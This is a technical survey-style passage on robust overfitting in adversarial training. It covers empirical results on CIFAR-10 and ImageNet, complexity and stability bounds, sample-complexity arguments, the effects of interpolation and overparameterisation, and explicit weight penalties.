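Wen and colleagues found that adversarial training narrows the gap between training and test loss on clean images. On attacked images, however, the gap is wide and grows as training continues. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 against an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 8/255. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end while robust training error kept falling, a pattern they called robust overfitting.

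They found the same rise on three other image collections and under $\ell_2$ attacks. When they continued training a published ImageNet model at a radius of 4/255, its robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Wider networks had lower robust error overall, but robust overfitting occurred at every width.

Stopping training early avoids most of this overfitting. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances clean and robust error, had a reported robust error of 43.4%. With the same architecture and test attack, Rice and colleagues reached 42.3% using plain adversarial training by keeping the best network from the run. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

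They also tried other remedies on a smaller network. The table gives the robust test error on CIFAR-10. For early stopping, they chose the stopping point using 1,000 held-out images.

| Remedy | Lowest during training | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (masking part of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
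| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

The two weight penalties did worst, which counts against the view that robust overfitting is simply a lack of regularisation. Penalties strong enough to stop the overfitting also kept the network from fitting the data. Only the extra images, combined with early stopping, clearly beat early stopping alone.

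Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, again found robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet, and noted that the proposed remedies lower robust test error by only a few percentage points. With ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10 images, the same kind of network reached zero training error and a test error of 4.1%. In Pan's 2026 benchmark, multi-step training with averaged weights still classified only about half of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Accuracy is higher with much larger networks and many generated training images. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2024, with about 94% on clean images.

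### The penalty appears in the test error too

Ridge regression adds a penalty to the training objective that is absent from the test error. In adversarial training, the robust test error contains the same penalty as the training objective. For a linear model with squared loss, subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{robust gap}=\Bigl(\mathbb E\,r^2-\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2\Bigr)+2\delta\|\beta\|_*\Bigl(\mathbb E|r|-\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i|r_i|\Bigr),$$

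where $r$ is the residual on a fresh example. The term $\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2$ is the same on both sides and cancels. What remains is the ordinary gap plus a second gap, in the mean absolute residual, which the attack multiplies by the size of the weights.

For a linear model with weights $(3,-4)$, an attack of $\ell_2$ radius 0.1 shifts each prediction by $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. Suppose the model fits every training label exactly and misses each fresh label by 1. Under squared loss, the clean gap is 1. Under attack, the training loss is $0.5^2=0.25$ and the test loss is $1.5^2=2.25$, so the robust gap is 2.

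For the robust task, then, adversarial training is ordinary training with no added penalty. It shrinks the weights, which can reduce overfitting as a side effect. But the perturbation radius sets the amount of shrinkage, and it depends on the attacker rather than on how much the model would otherwise overfit.

### The complexity of robust error

Learning theorists bound a gap of this kind by measuring how easily a class of models can fit noise. Rademacher complexity measures how closely, on average, the best model in the class can match random signs, $+1$ or $-1$, assigned to the $n$ training examples. With high probability, the robust test error of a linear classifier is at most the share of training examples with an attacked margin below 1, plus twice the Rademacher complexity of the attacked margins, plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$.

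The attacked margin is $y_ix_i^\top\beta-\delta\|\beta\|_*$. The first part gives the complexity of the clean problem. The second part is the same for every example, so it can only match the random signs through their mean $\bar\sigma$. If $\bar\sigma$ is positive, the best choice for this part is $\beta=0$, which contributes nothing. If $\bar\sigma$ is negative, the best choice is the largest dual norm in the class. Each case is equally likely, and $|\bar\sigma|$ is at most $1/\sqrt n$ on average, so

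$$\text{robust complexity}\ \le\ \text{clean complexity}+\frac{\delta}{2\sqrt n}\,\max_\beta\|\beta\|_*.$$

*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation. Dong Yin, Kannan Ramchandran and Peter Bartlett proved a bound of this form for $\ell_\infty$ attacks in 2019, along with a lower bound showing that the extra term is unavoidable up to a constant. Pranjal Awasthi, Natalie Frank and Mehryar Mohri extended the upper bound to other attack norms in 2020.

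For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the extra term depends on how large $\|\beta\|_1$ can be. If the class limits the $\ell_2$ norm to $W$, then $\|\beta\|_1$ can reach $W\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the number of features, and the extra term is $\delta W\sqrt p/(2\sqrt n)$. If the class limits the $\ell_1$ norm to $W$ instead, the extra term is $\delta W/(2\sqrt n)$, which does not depend on $p$.

The product $\delta\sqrt p$ is the greatest Euclidean length of an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation. When the class limits the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights to $W$, the clean complexity is at most $W/\sqrt n$ times the length of the longest input. A perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 has length at most 1.74, while the image typically has a length of around 30. The attack therefore adds only about 3% to the bound at a given $W$. It can raise the bound more by increasing $W$, because the weights must be larger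 to keep a margin of 1 after the attack.

For deep networks, bounds of this type are usually too loose to be useful. Tian points out that networks can fit random labels, so their Rademacher complexity is very large even when they generalise well. The bounds also cover every model in the class, so they can't explain why robust error rises at a particular stage of training.

### Why longer training hurts

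Stability analysis compares two runs of stochastic gradient descent on datasets that differ in a single example. If the two runs end with similar weights, no single example had much influence, and the generalisation gap must be small.

In ordinary training with a smooth convex loss, the two runs move apart only when they reach the example that differs, which is one step in $n$. In adversarial training, they can also move apart on the examples they share. A slight difference in the weights can move the worst perturbation to another point in the ball, which makes the gradient jump by an amount proportional to $\delta$. In linear regression, this jump occurs where a residual changes sign, which is the same kink that makes exact interpolation possible below the interpolation threshold.

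*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a bound with a term that grows with the radius and the number of steps $T$. Its results suggest that robust accuracy degrades at a rate between $\delta\sqrt T$ and $\delta T$. This explains why early stopping helps, and the theory also supports averaging the weights during training. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) added the data distribution and the starting weights to the bound.

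The term in $\delta T$ does not shrink as the number of examples grows, so these bounds can't explain why extra images help so much. But the role of the jumps has some practical support. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) replaces the adversarial loss with a smoothed version, which reduced robust overfitting in its experiments.

### Robustness can need more data

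Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that some problems need far more training data for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy, whatever the learning algorithm. Their main example has two Gaussian classes with opposite means.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 5 and a mean of $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class. A simple classifier uses the average of $y_ix_i$ over the training set as its weights. The table gives its approximate error rates, with an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.25.

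| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | about 50% |
| 2 | below 0.001% | 7% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 0.03% |

One training example is enough to classify clean inputs because the noise in the 10,000 weights mostly cancels when the classifier adds up the features. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack the noise does not cancel, and every noisy weight adds to the damage. The true weights would resist this attack easily, but one example is not enough to estimate them with the accuracy needed.

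Schmidt and colleagues proved that in this model the number of examples needed for robustness grows at least as fast as $\delta^2\sqrt p$, up to a logarithmic factor, while a single example can be enough for clean accuracy. The proof covers every algorithm, so regularisation can't remove this requirement.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data. In a second data model, where every feature is $+1$ or $-1$, a classifier can undo any attack of radius below 1 by rounding each feature back to the nearer value. Such a classifier needs no extra examples to be robust, but linear classifiers, which cannot round, still do.

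### Overfitting without noise

In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved that a model that fits noiseless training labels exactly can still have needlessly high robust error. They studied linear regression with independent Gaussian features and used only perturbations perpendicular to the true weights, which leave the correct output unchanged.

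Let the true weights have length 1. Split the error in the fitted weights into $A$, the squared error along the true direction, and $B$, the squared length of the perpendicular part. The clean error is $A+B$, and the robust error under an $\ell_2$ attack is

$$A+(1+\delta^2)B+\delta\sqrt{\tfrac8\pi\,B(A+B)}.$$

The attack works only through $B$. Calculating both errors for five features per example and a radius of 0.4 gives:

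| Model | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda=8$ | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| All weights zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The interpolator predicts best on clean inputs, but under attack it does worse than a model that ignores its inputs. Ridge regression reduces the length of the perpendicular part of the weights from 0.40 to 0.15, which lowers the error under attack by more than the lost signal raises it.

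Donhauser and colleagues trained these regressions without an attack, reasoning that standard $\ell_2$ adversarial training prevents interpolation. But it does so only when the attack radius exceeds the interpolation threshold, which is about 0.58 here for 1,000 examples and 5,000 features. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.4 would return the same interpolator, whose loss under attack would be 0.03 on the training set and 1.09 on the test set under an unrestricted $\ell_2$ attack of the same radius. This robustly overfitted model exactly minimises the adversarial training objective, with no label noise or optimisation error.

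The classification experiments did use adversarial training, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1. The data had 1,000 examples and 8,000 features, only one of which determined the label. As the ridge penalty was gradually weakened, robust test error kept rising well after the classifier had reached 100% robust training accuracy. Running gradient descent for longer without a penalty had the same effect.

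An $\ell_\infty$ attack of this size pushes about 8% of the training points across the true boundary, which amounts to label noise. To rule out this noise as the cause of the overfitting, Donhauser and colleagues repeated the training with perturbations that could not cross the boundary, and the overfitting remained.

They suggest that these models overfit because training favours a large *minimum* margin. With a strong ridge penalty, the loss is nearly linear, so training raises the average margin and can leave a few examples poorly fitted. As the penalty weakens, the classifier approaches the robust max-margin direction, which depends on the hardest examples. In high dimensions the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so raising every margin means spreading small weights over many irrelevant features. This increases the ratio of the $\ell_1$ to the $\ell_2$ norm, which tracked robust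 error closely in their simulations.

Flipping some of the training labels lowered the robust error of the unpenalised classifier. With enough wrong labels, no classifier can fit every attacked example, so training doesn't reach the max-margin direction. A tuned ridge penalty still did better, and Donhauser and colleagues don't recommend adding wrong labels.

### Interpolating noisy labels

Interpolating noisy labels is harmful for a simpler reason. A function that fits every training label also fits the most inaccurate ones, and an attacker can move a new input to the nearest training point with a bad label.

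Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, worked out how much this costs. Their results cover every interpolating method, including neural networks. They assume that the inputs are spread fairly evenly over a $p$-dimensional cube and that the true function has smoothness $s$. At its worst-case function, the best possible estimator has a squared error under attack of order

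$$\delta^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+p)}.$$

The first term is the unavoidable effect of moving the input, and the second is the usual cost of learning from $n$ examples. An interpolator has an additional error, the expected square of the largest noise term among the training points within reach of the attack. The number of such points is roughly proportional to $n\delta^p$, so there are three cases:

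- If $n\delta^p$ tends to zero, the extra error is of order $n\delta^p$.
- If $n\delta^p$ stays above a positive constant, the error does not tend to zero however large $n$ becomes.
- If $n\delta^p$ exceeds a large enough multiple of $\log n$, the error grows like $\log(n\delta^p)$.

More data can therefore make an interpolator less robust. If the input is a single number between 0 and 1 and the attack radius is 0.01, the attack can reach about 20 of 1,000 training points, and the largest noise term among them is typically about 2.2 standard deviations. With 10,000 training points, it can reach about 200, and the largest noise term is typically about 3.0.

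An estimator that fits the labels less closely can match the best possible rate, provided it may miss each label by a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$. No fixed number of noise standard deviations is enough.

In one simulation, an ordinary smoothing method's error under attack fell from 0.19 to 0.12 as the number of examples rose from 80 to 300, while an interpolating version's error rose from 1.23 to 2.25. In another experiment, a neural network learned to predict cars' fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the data, its clean error rose by 14%, while its error under attack more than doubled.

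The network was not adversarially trained, so this experiment is about interpolation rather than robust overfitting as Rice and colleagues defined it. The theory is also hard to apply to images because it assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the cube, and images occupy only a small part of it. Under that assumption, the formula predicts almost no harm from interpolation on CIFAR-10, because $n\delta^p$ is practically zero in 3,072 dimensions.

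### Do more features help or hurt?

In *The Curse of Overparametrization in Adversarial Training* (2024), Hamed Hassani and Adel Javanmard calculated the robust error of adversarially trained random feature models. Overparameterised models have the lowest error without an attack, but not under stronger attacks. Peng and Yang note that these adversarially trained models do not interpolate, so the harm comes from the number of features and not from an exact fit.

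More features can also make the minimum-norm interpolator more robust. Suppose a model must reproduce a signal and has $p$ identical copies of it as features. The interpolator with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm gives each copy a weight of $1/p$, so its weight vector has norm $1/\sqrt p$. With 100 copies, an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 0.1 shifts the output by at most 0.01. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of the same radius can still shift it by 0.1, because it can change every copy by 0.1 and the weights sum to 1.

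Ribeiro and Schön's 2022 analysis of linear regression also shows, more generally, that extra features can make an interpolator more robust or more brittle, depending on whether the relevant norm of its weights shrinks or grows. In the noiseless Gaussian regression above, the interpolator's $\ell_2$ norm is $\sqrt{n/p}$, which falls as features are added. Its $\ell_1$ norm stays near $0.8\sqrt n$, or about 25 for 1,000 examples, even if the true weights have an $\ell_1$ norm of 1.

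Higher dimension helps Peng and Yang's interpolators because it leaves more room between the training points. With $n$ training points in $p$ dimensions, the attack radius at which the error stops converging is of order $n^{-1/p}$. For 1,000 examples, ignoring constants, this is 0.001 in one dimension and 0.1 in three. Rice and colleagues found that robust error kept falling as they made image networks wider, which is more encouraging than the random feature theory.

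### Adding an explicit penalty

If the penalty inside adversarial training is part of the robust task itself, a second penalty can still help control overfitting. The complexity bound also suggests penalising the weights, using the norm dual to the one that measures the attack.

Vilucchio and colleagues tested this for linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs, in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow at a fixed ratio. They added a penalty $\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|^r$ to the adversarial loss, which is the lasso penalty when $r=1$ and the ridge penalty when $r=2$. In this limit, the robust error depends on only three properties of the trained weights: their alignment with the true weights, their length and their dual norm. Vilucchio and colleagues derived equations for all three, and simulations with 1,000 features agreed with the results.

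With few examples per feature and a strong $\ell_\infty$ attack, the $\ell_1$ penalty gave the lowest robust error, even with $\lambda$ tuned separately for each penalty. Splitting robust error into ordinary mistakes and correct answers that the attack can flip suggests why. As the number of examples per feature approached zero, the share of flipped answers vanished only for the $\ell_1$ penalty. With weaker attacks or more data, the ridge penalty could be better.

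With as many examples as features, the best penalty moved from $r = 2$ towards $r = 1$ as the attack radius grew, and a value between the two did best at intermediate radii. For attacks that can move some features further than others, the best penalty was again the dual norm, which penalises the more exposed features more heavily.

They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and the $\ell_1$ penalty again gave the lowest robust error. This is weaker evidence, because they used the same $\lambda$ for every norm and all the error rates were close to 1%.

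Little of this carries over directly to deep networks, as the results of Rice and colleagues show. The $\ell_1$ penalty had a lower final robust error than the $\ell_2$ penalty (53.0% against 55.2%), but its best error during training was higher. In a deep network, unlike a linear model, the sum of the absolute weights does not measure how far an $\ell_\infty$ attack can move the output. As in Zhang and Li's kernel example, the function can also be flat at the training inputs and steep elsewhere.

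### A training distribution that gets harder to learn

Tian offers a different explanation, based on how the attacked images change during training. Each update to the network also changes the attack, so the network is effectively training on a new distribution at every step. If those distributions become harder to learn, the robust gap could grow even if the network's capacity stays the same.

To test this, Tian saved networks at several points during adversarial training and used each one to perturb both the training and the test images. A new network then trained on the perturbed images in the ordinary way, from random weights, until it made no training errors. Its test error on CIFAR-10 depended strongly on which network had produced the perturbations:

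| Source of the perturbations | Test error of the new network |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 4.1% |
| Untrained network | 6.1% |
| Network after 80 passes | 11.4% |
| Network after 200 passes | 24.9% |

In a repeat of the experiment, the error rose from 3.6% to 27.7% between the 80th and the 120th pass, just as robust overfitting began. The two experiments give different figures for the 80th pass, but both show a steep rise later. The two kinds of error also rose together on CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet, but neither rose on MNIST.

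Tian traces the difficulty to "local dispersion", which measures how far apart the attack sends two slightly different copies of the same image. If nearby images receive very different perturbations, a perturbed training image reveals less about a similar perturbed test image. Local dispersion rose during adversarial training, and Tian proved a bound on the new network's gap that grows with it. The thesis does not explain why the dispersion rises.

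Donhauser and colleagues found robust overfitting in linear classifiers, where the attack adds no dispersion at any stage of training. The worst perturbation of an input in a linear classifier depends only on its label and the weights, so two nearby inputs of the same class always move by the same amount in the same direction. Rising dispersion is therefore not necessary for robust overfitting.

The experiment with new networks is evidence against blaming the overfitting on the extra complexity of robust error. Those networks were trained and tested on fixed images, with no worst case in either objective, so that complexity can't account for their mistakes. Something about the late perturbations must make the images harder to learn from.

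This still doesn't establish that the harder images *cause* robust overfitting. A network that has started to memorise its training images may respond erratically to small changes, which would make its attacks more scattered. Tian found that stronger weight decay reduced both the robust gap and the new networks' test error, but weight decay changes the network and its attacks together, so the result is consistent with either one causing the other.

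A better test would reduce the scatter of the attack without weakening it or shrinking the weights. One option is to replace the sign function in the standard $\ell_\infty$ attack, which Tian argues from a separate stability bound contributes to robust overfitting. The sign function can turn a tiny change in a gradient near zero into a full step in the opposite direction. A smoother function would scatter the perturbations less, but the new attack would have to be equally strong for a fair comparison.
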